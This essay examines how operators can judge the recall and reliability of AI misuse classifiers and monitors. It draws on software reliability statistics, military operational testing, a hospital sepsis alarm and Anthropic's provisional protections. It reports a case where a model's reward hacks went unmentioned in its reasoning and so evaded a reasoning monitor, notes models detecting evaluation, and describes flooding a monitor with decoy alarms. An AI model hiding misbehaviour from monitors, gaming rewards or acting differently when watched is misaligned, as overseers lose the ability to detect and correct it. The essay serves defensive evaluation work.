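A manager who has to decide whether to keep a service open cares less about the miss rate than about whether something will go badly wrong next month. Littlewood and Strigini addressed this kind of question for aircraft controls, reactor shutdown systems and other software whose failure could kill people. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer starts with no opinion about that rate. After a period t₀ without failure, the chance of getting through a further period t is then

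t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for six weeks without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another six without failing. The operator can be 90% confident only that it will run for another one-ninth of that time, which is less than five days.

Regulators usually required civil airliners to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the formula above, it would take a billion hours of failure-free operation, about 114,000 years, to give even odds of another billion hours without failure. Strong prior beliefs could shorten the wait, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, an observer who wanted to show a median time to failure of a million hours, but was willing to test for only a thousand, essentially had to believe the million-hour figure before testing began.

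Littlewood and Strigini considered the objection that nobody is completely ignorant about a system built by competent engineers. They accepted that people could argue over how to represent ignorance, but replied that this could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They were also doubtful about relying on a developer's reputation. If all n products of a method have succeeded, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2), which is 86% for a vendor that has produced five good monitors.

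One solution, they suggested, is to design the rest of the system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Similarly, the operator of an AI monitor can hope to demonstrate a recall of 99%, but showing that the monitor misses at most one harmful case in a million would take about three million seeded tests without a miss.

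The same research group at City, University of London, later tried to make more use of prior knowledge without asking people to invent a whole prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support, then derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) apply this method to self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. In the simplest version, the assessor gives one number, P, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault and so will never cause an accident of the kind in question.

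Suppose such a system has run without an accident for some period, and the question is whether it will get through another period of the same length. Let s be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first one. The chance of an accident in the second is

(1 − P) × s × (1 − s) / (P + (1 − P) × s)

Nobody knows s, so the method uses whichever value makes the result worst. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly safe one will probably survive the next period too. The worst case lies in between, a system with roughly even odds of having got this far. If P is 82%, the chance of an accident cannot exceed about 5%, whatever s is. Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P has to be for other periods and levels of confidence:

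| Further operation, as a multiple of the record so far | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

After 30 days without an accident, an operator who is 50% sure that a system is free of dangerous faults can be 95% confident that the next six days will also be accident-free. If they are, the longer record lets the operator look further ahead. This is the "bootstrapping" in the paper's title, in which limited confidence justifies limited operation, and that operation provides evidence for more.

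The record has to be measured by how much the tool has been used, not by how many days have passed. If use grows steadily from zero, the first month's record covers less than a month ahead, because the tool will be used more in the second month. With P at 82%, the record covers about 12 days.

These claims are useful, but three things limit them for an AI monitor. The first is that they rely on some confidence that the tool will never fail. Bishop and colleagues would not expect substantial confidence in this for a self-driving car on public roads. They offer an approximation instead: during the first stretch of operation, a very small failure probability has almost the same effect as zero. A misuse classifier facing inventive attackers is at least as hard a case. If it misses 1% of harmful cases, the approximation holds only while the number of such cases is well below 100.

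Confidence formed before operation can also be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) add the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where assessments made before operation were far off.

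Another assumption is that successive uses are independent and equally risky. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) compares confidence calculated on that assumption with the lowest confidence that an assessor's stated beliefs allow. The two are close at first, but as clean tests accumulate, the figure that assumes independence approaches certainty and can become the most optimistic conclusion available. A long clean run can eventually even reduce the pessimistic figure, because if outcomes tend to repeat, a poor system can produce a very long run of successes before it fails, and the longer the run, the more plausible that explanation becomes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that this reversal cannot happen if the assessor believes the system might be perfect, as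 when an assessor is 70% sure that a simple reactor protection system has no faults. Few people would say that a language model reading other language models' work might be perfect.

A clean record is also harder to establish for a monitor than for a car, because people notice crashes. Six weeks without a known miss may mean that nobody noticed the misses or that nobody attacked. If nobody attacked, a monitor that was switched off would have had the same record. As long as serious incidents reliably come to light, an operator can use these methods to support a claim about the whole service, such as "we are 95% confident of no serious incident next month". Such a claim does not establish the monitor's recall or justify dropping the other checks that helped prevent incidents.

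### When the record expires

All of these calculations depend on the future resembling the past. For an AI monitor, the tool, the model it monitors and the kinds of users would all have to stay the same, but any of them can change within weeks.

A change to a model can weaken a monitor even if the monitor stays the same. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common. The share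 of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. Even so, a monitor that reads the reasoning and catches a hack only when the model mentions it could have had recall as high as 88.8% at the start of the run, but no higher than 63.6% at the end. Its operator would probably have seen fewer alarms and might have concluded that the model was behaving better. Seeded tests made from older transcripts would not have revealed the problem, because the reasoning in those transcripts still mentions the hacks. Operators therefore need fresh test cases from each new model, including cases where the harmful act appears in the model's actions but not in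 its reasoning.

Sometimes nobody has a test for an important change in a model. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was very good at controlling its written reasoning, but that people did not know this at its release because the benchmark for this did not yet exist.

When a tool misses a case, the developer will usually retrain it or move its threshold, and the tool will then catch that case. This is not new evidence about other cases, since the developer made the change with that case in mind. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired system for a long time. Later repairs also bring smaller gains, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system they examined, the average time between failures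 rose less than fourfold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

A monitor's track record can become outdated when its users change, even if the software stays the same. If a monitor has been used on a company's own programmers for two months, few people have tried to get past it, so its record will be a poor guide to its recall once the service opens to the public.

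*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that allow evidence from before a change to be used after it, provided there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. It may be easy to argue that a bug fix with a narrow effect is an improvement. It is much harder to argue this for a new model, which can be better at its work and also, like Astra, better at controlling the reasoning that a monitor reads.

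Release schedules leave little time to build a new record. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, leaving gaps of 84 and 69 days. If the monitor missed none, a team that can write 20 realistic, independent test cases a week could show a recall of 95% in three weeks, but showing 99% would take 15 weeks, longer than either gap. Customers who upgrade at once have to start most of the work again, though they can keep their record by staying on an older version. Random audits would be even slower. At one miss per million silent sessions, an operator who read 10,000 of them every day would have expected to find 0.84 misses between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 0.69 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The chance of finding none was close to even in each period.

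## What does testing in real use find that a developer's tests miss?

Developers mostly test a tool against its specification, in conditions they choose. When future users test it in realistic conditions, they can also find that the specification left out something important or that an opponent can easily fool the tool. The US military has tested major weapons in both ways for decades, so there is a long record of what user testing finds and of arguments about its cost.

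### Developmental and operational testing

Engineers use developmental testing to learn how well a design is progressing. Operational testing comes later. Each armed service has its own operational test agency, which represents the units that will use the system. The comparison below draws mainly on GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015).

| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
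| Who runs it | Contractors, laboratories and government engineers | A test agency of the armed service |
| Who uses the system | Mostly specialists | Troops like those who will use it in the field |
| What they test | Designs and prototypes | Units from the first production run |
| Conditions | Mostly controlled | Realistic combat, including the expected enemy |

Operational testers assess how effective and how suitable a system is. Effectiveness is how well typical users can accomplish their mission with the system in the expected environment, given their training, their tactics and the threat they face. Suitability is how well they can keep it in service in the field, which depends on its reliability, safety and compatibility with other equipment. An AI monitor would be effective if the reviewers who get its alarms stopped harmful sessions in time while attackers were trying to evade it.

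Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. Manufacturers first build a new weapon in small numbers, a stage called low-rate initial production. Under section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme may not go beyond this stage until it has completed initial operational testing. The office's director must approve the test plan in advance, then report whether the testing was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is "effective and suitable for combat". The Pentagon cannot make its final decision to expand production until the defence committees in Congress have received that report.

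The law also bars the contractor's employees from taking part in the test, except in jobs they would also do when the weapon is used in combat. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for judging it. A programme cannot satisfy the rule with an assessment based only on computer models, simulation or documents.

The restriction applies to production, so the military can still use a weapon early. If the Pentagon puts a system into operation before the production decision, the U.S. Code requires the director's report only "as soon as practicable", so troops may depend on the system before anyone has told them how well it works.

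### Four cases from the test office

In a 2016 briefing, the test office described systems whose requirements or early tests had been misleading. These examples show how a developer's tests can go wrong, but not how common such problems are, because the office chose them itself.

The first was a set of ground sensors that infantry soldiers would leave in open country or in buildings to detect and classify whatever came near. Engineers improved the sensors after tests in 2008. In 2009 the contractor ran three technical field tests, and there was a limited test with users, according to *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Increment 1 Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)*. The sensors met their specification, but soldiers spoofed them in a 2010 trial, and most of the alarms the sensors then sent were false.

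Spoofing can sharply lower a sensor's precision without changing its recall. Suppose ten intruders pass and the sensors detect nine, with one false alarm, for a precision of 90%. If the enemy sets off another 50 alarms, precision falls to 15%. Attackers could do the same to an AI monitor by sending harmless requests that look dangerous. The example monitor described earlier raises 1,019 alarms a day, 19 of them true. A team that reads 200 alarms, chosen at random, would find about four of the true ones on average. With 4,000 decoys added, it would find fewer than one. A developer who measures the false-positive rate on ordinary users' requests would miss this weakness.

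A minehunting system had a different problem, because its requirement set no limit on false alarms. In principle, a sensor can meet a detection requirement by marking every rock on the seabed as a possible mine. Suppose it finds all 20 mines in a channel but also marks 400 harmless objects, and a crew needs half an hour to check each one. Checking the harmless objects alone would take 200 hours, and ships would have to wait. Operational testers can catch this because they measure how long it takes to clear the channel.

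The average score for a radar-warning system, which tells a crew that an enemy radar has detected them, hid poor results against the newest threats. Suppose there are 20 types of radar, and the system recognises 17 old ones 98% of the time and three new ones 25% of the time. Its average is 87%. If new types make up four-fifths of the radars a crew meets, the system will recognise only about 40% overall. A misuse classifier could have the same hidden weakness if its developer averages recall over many old attacks. Operators should ask for recall on each type of attack, especially the most recent.

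The test office also described a submarine that testers judged against its predecessor instead of a fixed threshold. This can be fairer when the difficulty of the test affects the score. Suppose a company writes 100 hard attacks, and its new monitor catches 62 while its old one catches 41. The new monitor fails a 90% requirement but is clearly better than the old one. The company has good reason to switch monitors, but also to keep its manual review, since the new monitor missed 38 of the attacks.

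### Rules for testing military AI

In December 2024, the Department of Defense's test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous military systems. Under its rules, developers use training data to build a model and validation data to tune it, and they share a further test set with the government's testers so that both sides evaluate the model consistently. The testers also keep an independent set that shares no examples with the others and that developers never see. This set should represent real operations and include erroneous inputs and kinds of cases that were absent from training, and testers should add to it over time.

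The testers can see the developer's training data, which they need to check whether their own cases are really new, but the developer can't see the testers' cases. For buyers of AI safety tools, the arrangement is usually reversed. They can't see the vendor's training data, but they often have to send their test cases through the vendor's servers. Unless the contract stops the vendor from keeping those cases, the buyer can't assume that they will still be new to the next version.

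The Department of Defense also suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operating environment. This can considerably change the estimate of a tool's performance. Suppose an operator runs 300 seeded tests on an agent monitor, and 15 of them are sessions lasting over an hour. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful short sessions but only 60% of the long ones, so its overall recall is about 93%. If 40% of harmful sessions in live use are long, the operator should expect recall of 81%. That estimate is uncertain because the figure for long sessions comes from only 15 tests, so the operator should next write more long tests.

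Testers have to evaluate the whole system, including the people who use it. This includes assessing whether users can predict what the system will do, recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Testers also check whether compressing or converting a model for different hardware changes its performance. This could matter for a safety classifier if the vendor tests a large version but runs a smaller, cheaper one on live traffic.

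Testing continues after the system enters service. Programme managers must set out in advance what would trigger a new round of tests. Testers must help detect drift, a change in the data the system receives, and support ways of switching the system off or going back to an earlier version if it performs badly. Going back to an earlier version may be less useful for an AI monitor than it sounds. OpenAI tunes its activity-reading classifiers separately for each model, so an operator who goes back to last month's classifier might also have to go back to last month's model.

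The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, and the department said it would update the text when test procedures for them had matured. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's newer name, has entries as late as July 2026 and shows no change to the manual. The Pentagon's test rules for AI therefore do not cover a monitor that uses a language model to read another model's work. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples is closer to what the manual covers, though the requests it sorts may be as varied as a language model's inputs.

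### How live traffic differs from a test set

Even without an attacker, live traffic can differ from test data enough to make a safety tool perform worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes Google's work on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. It reports that existing designs had trouble when they moved from short inputs to long ones. New designs dealt with the length problem, but the researchers also had to train on varied data to get good results across other changes, such as multi-turn conversations and deliberate attempts to evade the probes. They tested for these changes because they expected them in production, so a buyer whose traffic differs in some other way has no such evidence that the probes will work.

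This failure was milder than the one Abbasi and colleagues found when they moved detectors to a new agent benchmark. Together, the two results suggest that developers can often fix a difference between test data and live use, but only once they notice it.

Operators may struggle to notice such differences by watching for drift, which Rao and colleagues list among the main difficulties in monitoring deployed AI. Participants in their workshops asked how to tell when a model had become stale, and whether anyone had established a baseline to compare it with. To confirm that performance has fallen, an operator needs the right answers for recent cases, and these are often late, expensive or unavailable. Some of the work they cite therefore calls for methods that need few such answers.

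An operator with no labels can still compare the number of alarms from day to day, but will notice changes in false alarms much sooner than changes in misses. If a harmless new topic becomes popular and raises the example monitor's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, the operator will see about 200 more alarms a day, which is obvious at once. A new attack method that cuts the monitor's recall from 95% to 50% would reduce alarms by only nine a day, well within the usual daily variation. Even if nothing else changed, it would take nearly four months of data for the drop in the daily average to reach three standard errors. Comparing the tool's scores or the content of requests can reveal more, but a successful new attack may look much like ordinary traffic.

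Acting on a tool's alarms can make drift harder to detect. One participant asked how linking monitoring more tightly to intervention affects that detection. When a classifier blocks a request, nobody sees what the user would have done with the answer, so the operator loses some of the evidence about whether the block was right. Shadow mode, in which the classifier flags requests without blocking them, keeps that evidence but lets the harm go ahead. As a compromise, operators can review a random sample of blocked requests, but reviewers still have to guess what the users intended.

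Users' complaints are also a biased source. Participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy. So customers wrongly flagged by a misuse classifier may well complain, while an attacker who gets past it has no reason to report it. An operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the tool more permissive.

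Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in deployment. A monitor's recall in staged tests may therefore be a poor guide to its recall on real misbehaviour.

### The Epic sepsis alarm

A well-known case of this problem is a hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, offered a model that used those records to score each patient's risk. Epic developed the model with data from three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before there was much independent evidence of its accuracy.

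*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the scores from Epic's sepsis model for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%), and 12% of those alarms would have been correct. It would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (a recall of 33%).

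The researchers also asked what the alarm added to the hospital's existing care. Of all the patients with sepsis, the alarm identified only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics promptly. Operators of AI monitors can make the same comparison by counting the harmful sessions that only the monitor caught.

Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning that a hospital needs to do before using the model. The objection was reasonable for the alarm figures, which depend on the threshold. But moving the threshold does not change the AUROC, so the choice of threshold could not explain why the model ranked patients so much worse than Epic had reported. And if local tuning is necessary, a hospital can learn little from the vendor's headline figure about how the model will perform on the first day.

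Part of the problem was that the original model could take account of treatment that clinicians had already ordered, such as antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUROC was 0.87 over a patient's whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. This suggests the model was partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. An AI monitor could similarly rely on people's suspicions if its test transcripts include the moment when a person stepped in.

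Epic later revised the model. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. These changes address the faults that outside researchers had found, but training on local data also makes each hospital's version different, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

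A randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland had a better result. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent the alarm to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and not for others. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alarm and 3.0 hours without it. The trial had only 598 patients, but unlike the Michigan study, it measured what happened when staff used the alarm.

### Does operational testing cause delays?

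Weapon programme managers have long complained that operational testers ask for too much. Managers are responsible for cost and schedule, while testers have to find out whether the system works, so they naturally disagree about when to stop testing.

GAO examined the complaint in 2015. Armed services officials said that 42 of the 454 programmes the test office oversaw between 2010 and 2014 had significant disputes with it. GAO studied ten of the most serious disputes, found that the office had valid concerns in all of them, and concluded that only three had considerable effects on cost or schedule. Two of those, about a destroyer and the F-35 fighter, added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs. The third, about whether to postpone survivability tests on an aircraft carrier for several years, was still unresolved.

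This is fairly good evidence that disputes with the test office were not a major cause of delay. The services had good reason to name the cases that hurt them most, and they could name fewer than one programme in ten. But GAO was studying disputes, so its findings are weaker evidence about how long testing takes when nobody objects to it. Some officials also thought the office had asked for more than necessary without considering what a programme could afford.

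A later report, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), blamed much of the delay on optimistic plans. Managers assume that a weapon will do well in its tests, and when it does not, they have to spend time and money on repairs. In these cases, testing often only reveals the problems that cause the delay. But GAO did think the Pentagon could test faster by involving testers from the start and running smaller tests throughout development.

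In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the test office. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order cut the staff from 94 to 46, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. CBS News gave a different count, from 118 civilian posts to 30, and reported that the order also ended contractor support.

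Critics answered that the decision would not save money in the end. In a June letter to Hegseth, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, said it would lead to deaths and waste public money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argued that fielding faulty weapons would eventually cost the Pentagon far more than it saved. Neither side's forecast is easy to check, because an avoided failure has no recorded cost to compare with the cost of the tests.

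The cuts' effect on the office is better documented. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff said they now had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. The cuts were not the only reason, since some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others. As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual steps. Fast-track programmes are the most likely to reach troops with little testing.

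The public can now also see less of the results. By August 2026 the test office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the department had still given no analysis to justify the reorganisation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

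GAO reported staff members' warnings that weapons might reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Defense News pointed out in its copy of Scanlon's article that GAO had found a greater risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon in service. The lack of a confirmed case only weakly supports the cuts, because the office that would have documented the shortfalls now has about half its former staff.

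## What does a provisional declaration of capability promise?

The US military often announces that a new weapon has reached "initial operational capability" years before operational testing ends. Developers make similar announcements when they put an AI safety tool into service. Operators need to know exactly what such an announcement covers, because it can be true without showing much about how well the system works.

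### Initial and full operational capability

DAU, the Pentagon's training school for procurement staff, publishes the standard definitions in *IOC/FOC*. A system reaches initial operational capability when some of the units due to receive it have it and can use and maintain it. It reaches full operational capability when this is true of all those units. Each system's Capability Development Document contains the detailed criteria.

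These definitions cover people and support as well as equipment. The Department of Defense definition of full capability requires an "adequately trained, equipped and supported military force or unit". An unofficial guide, AcqNotes' *Full Operational Capability (FOC)*, includes support, training and logistics in initial capability too. The equivalent for an AI monitor would be enough trained reviewers to handle its alarms and someone to repair it when it breaks. A company could have both without knowing the monitor's recall.

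The armed service that will use a weapon usually makes the declaration. Congress required the U.S. Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force to set dates for the F-35 fighter, and they responded with *F-35 Initial Operational Capability* (2013). For the Marines' version, the F-35B, the first squadron needed 10 to 16 aircraft running Block 2B software, along with trained Marines, spare parts, tools, manuals and a logistics computer system. The squadron also had to be capable of five kinds of mission, including attacks in support of ground troops. The Navy chose to wait for later software, Block 3F, so "initial operational capability" meant different things for two versions of the same aircraft.

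None of the criteria for the F-35B's declaration required it to pass operational testing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects in *Pentagon Testing Office Calls Foul on F-35B "Operational Test"* that such declarations have traditionally depended on combat-realistic testing, as the F-22 fighter's did in 2005. If so, practice varies, and a reader has to check the criteria to learn whether a declaration required such testing.

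### The F-35B in July 2015

General Joseph Dunford, the head of the Marine Corps, declared initial operational capability for the F-35B on 31 July 2015. The squadron had ten aircraft, the minimum required, and had finished a five-day readiness inspection two weeks before. According to the Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines Corps declares the F-35B operational* (2015), the Corps had trained more than 50 pilots and certified about 500 maintenance staff. Dunford tied the declaration to criteria that the services had sent to Congress. He also said the squadron could perform all five kinds of mission, and he didn't mention any limits.

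*F-35 JSF*, a chapter in the annual report for 2015 from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes considerable limits. A Block 2B aircraft could carry only two bombs and two air-to-air missiles. Its threat displays were ambiguous, and pilots would need outside help to avoid threats, find targets and get accurate coordinates for precision attacks. In 11 of 12 weapons tests, the test controllers had to step in to overcome faults so that the aircraft could find and engage its target. An AI monitor would have a similar record if an engineer had to point it to the suspicious session before it raised an alarm.

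The most public evidence for the declaration was a trial on the ship USS Wasp in May 2015, which the Marine Corps called "Operational Test One". Nine days before the declaration, the test office, DOT&E, wrote in *Observations on the Marine Corps F-35B Demonstration on USS Wasp* (2015) that the trial was not an operational test "in either a formal or an informal sense". The aircraft were not cleared to carry weapons, and some of their combat sensors were missing or restricted. More than 20 other aircraft that would normally share the ship were absent. Contractors helped the Marines a lot with repairs, and spare parts came from shore faster than they could in a real deployment. The programme had scheduled an operational evaluation of Block 2B, but that plan ended in April 2014.

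Even with this help, the Marines struggled to keep more than two or three of the six jets flyable on any given day, and POGO found they flew only 70% of the planned hours. The test office put availability at about 55% and said a six-jet detachment would need around 80% to fly four aircraft together consistently. If jets break down independently, the chance that at least four of the six are flyable is 90% at 80% availability and 44% at 55%.

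The Marine Corps replied, in a CNN story carried by GantNews, that the criticism lacked context. It said it had wanted to show that ordinary F-35Bs could operate from a ship, and that they had done so. It pointed to successful missile shots and bomb drops in other tests, and said the F-35B could support ground troops in places where the Corps's older aircraft would not survive.

The comparison with older aircraft matters to a commander who has to send some aircraft. But the reply did not answer the test office's main point, that the trial could not show whether the aircraft was effective in combat. The U.S. Marine Corps (2015) had also encouraged people to read more into the trial than it could show, describing it in a photo caption as the first phase of testing that would evaluate "the full spectrum of F-35B measures of suitability and effectiveness".

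A commander could infer from the declaration that the squadron had its aircraft, trained people and permission to use certain weapons, but not how many jets would fly on a given day or how well they would perform against modern air defences. It also gave pilots no reason to assume that an empty threat display meant there were no threats.

The two sides were still describing the aircraft differently at a Senate hearing in April 2016. Kendall and Bogdan (2016), two of the officials responsible for the programme, listed the declaration as an accomplishment that gave commanders a fighter "capable of operations". The test office's director, Gilmore (2016), said that the F-35 "remains immature and provides limited combat capability". Both statements can be true, because a declaration of initial capability means only that the aircraft has reached a minimum useful form.

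The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review, more than eight years after the declaration. By then a new hardware configuration was on the way. DOT&E expected dedicated operational testing of that configuration to begin about two years after the first deliveries. The 2015 declaration covered Block 2B, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the newer aircraft work.

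### Anthropic's provisional protections

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers that block help with weapons, and security measures against theft of the model. Under the company's policy at the time, a model needed these protections if it could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" in its announcement, as quoted by Longterm Wiki.

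Anthropic's judgement that the model needed the protections was provisional. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said that it might return to the lower level, ASL-2, if further study showed that they were unnecessary. On the separate question of how well the protections worked, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that they met the company's standard, though Anthropic also expected the first version to need correction.

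A customer who heard only "ASL-3 is active" could easily have overestimated what the protections covered. At first the classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explained that the company was mainly trying to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It was not trying to stop narrower jailbreaks or block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Outside testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might work, and Anthropic had found ways to fix them. The company said some false positives were inevitable and planned to measure them in use.

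The Marine Corps and Anthropic were taking different risks. The F-35B's pilots could die if it was not ready, whereas unnecessary protections on Opus 4 would use some extra computing and block some legitimate requests. But Anthropic was also relying on its protections to some extent, because if Opus 4 really was above the threshold, the safety of releasing it depended on how well they worked.

The uncertainty remained in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) reported that it had kept and improved the protections but that some models were in a "zone of ambiguity". These models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models tend to come out before such studies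 finish.

That month Anthropic also rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. ASL labels now describe the protections on existing models, and the company no longer sets fixed lists of controls for future levels. Readers who remember the old meaning may misunderstand the labels.

The provisional status had no end date, and nine months later the question behind it was still unresolved. Such a delay does little harm when the status adds a protection. It would do much more harm if a company had provisionally cancelled its manual review.

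### Stating how much is known

Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), at Sandia National Laboratories and two other institutions, propose a more systematic way to describe a system. Their paper, *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model*, scores a system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. Level 1 means that nobody has usefully addressed the dimension, level 2 that someone has taken basic steps, level 3 that the work is systematic and level 4 that it is comprehensive. A system must meet every criterion for a level to receive that score, and each score applies to one task.

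They tried the model on ChatGPT, running GPT-4, as a source of answers about nuclear science for an analyst, and on PhaseNet, a program that picks out earthquake waves in Italian sensor data:

| Dimension | What the score reflects | ChatGPT | PhaseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance characterisation | How well people have measured performance on the task | 2 | 3 |
| Bias and robustness | How well people know where and when it fails | 2 | 1 |
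| Transparency | How well users can understand its outputs | 1 | 2 |
| Safety and security | Protection against misuse and tampering | 2 | 1 |
| Usability | Interface, training and documentation | 3 | 1 |

The performance score measures how well people know a system's performance, whether that performance is good or bad. ChatGPT did well on a general science benchmark but got only a 2, because nobody had tested it systematically on nuclear questions. PhaseNet got a 3 with a recall of 80%, give or take 5 points. A monitor that misses most attacks could also get a 3 if its operator had carefully measured how often it misses them. The operator could then plan other checks to cover the weakness.

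A new monitor supported only by a vendor's benchmark would probably be at level 2. It would reach level 3 only if someone tested it systematically on the operator's own kind of traffic and estimated the uncertainty. For level 4, someone would also have to measure how well the monitor and its reviewers perform together.

Steinmetz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the criteria are subjective. The scores also have no expiry date, and a single digit leaves out the figures an operator needs to decide whether to drop a check. The scores work better as a summary of a declaration than as a replacement for one.

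### A declaration for an AI monitor

A useful declaration could fit on one page. This example is for the agent monitor discussed earlier, which had 300 seeded tests, 15 of them in sessions lasting over an hour. The precision figures and other details are invented:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Uses covered | Reviewers may act on alarms about coding agents. Random review of silent sessions continues in full. |
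| Recall, shorter sessions | 95% (271 of 285 tests), with a 95% interval of 92% to 97% |
| Recall, sessions over an hour | 60% (9 of 15 tests), with a 95% interval of 32% to 84% |
| Precision | 2% (8 of 400 alarms, chosen at random), with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 3.9% |
| Staff | Six trained reviewers, enough for 250 alarms a day |
| Conditions not tested | Attackers who know how the monitor works; requests in languages other than English |
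| Expiry | After 60 days, or as soon as anyone changes the monitor, its threshold or the model it checks |
| Who may withdraw it | The head of security, without the product team's agreement |

The precision figure is good enough for planning reviewers' work. The recall figure for long sessions is too uncertain to justify assuming that a session is safe because the monitor didn't flag it, since the monitor might catch anywhere from a third of the harmful ones to more than four-fifths. Even the narrow interval for shorter sessions accounts only for sampling error, so the operator also has to list the untested conditions.

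The Pentagon reviews systems in service, starting at initial operational capability. According to AcqNotes' *Initial Operational Capability*, these reviews normally recur every three to five years, or sooner if the design changes or performance problems appear. Three years is far too long to wait for a monitor whose developer may replace the underlying model within three months, but the triggers for an earlier review would work well. When the declaration expires, the operator can keep the monitor running but should stop relying on it for anything the declaration had permitted.

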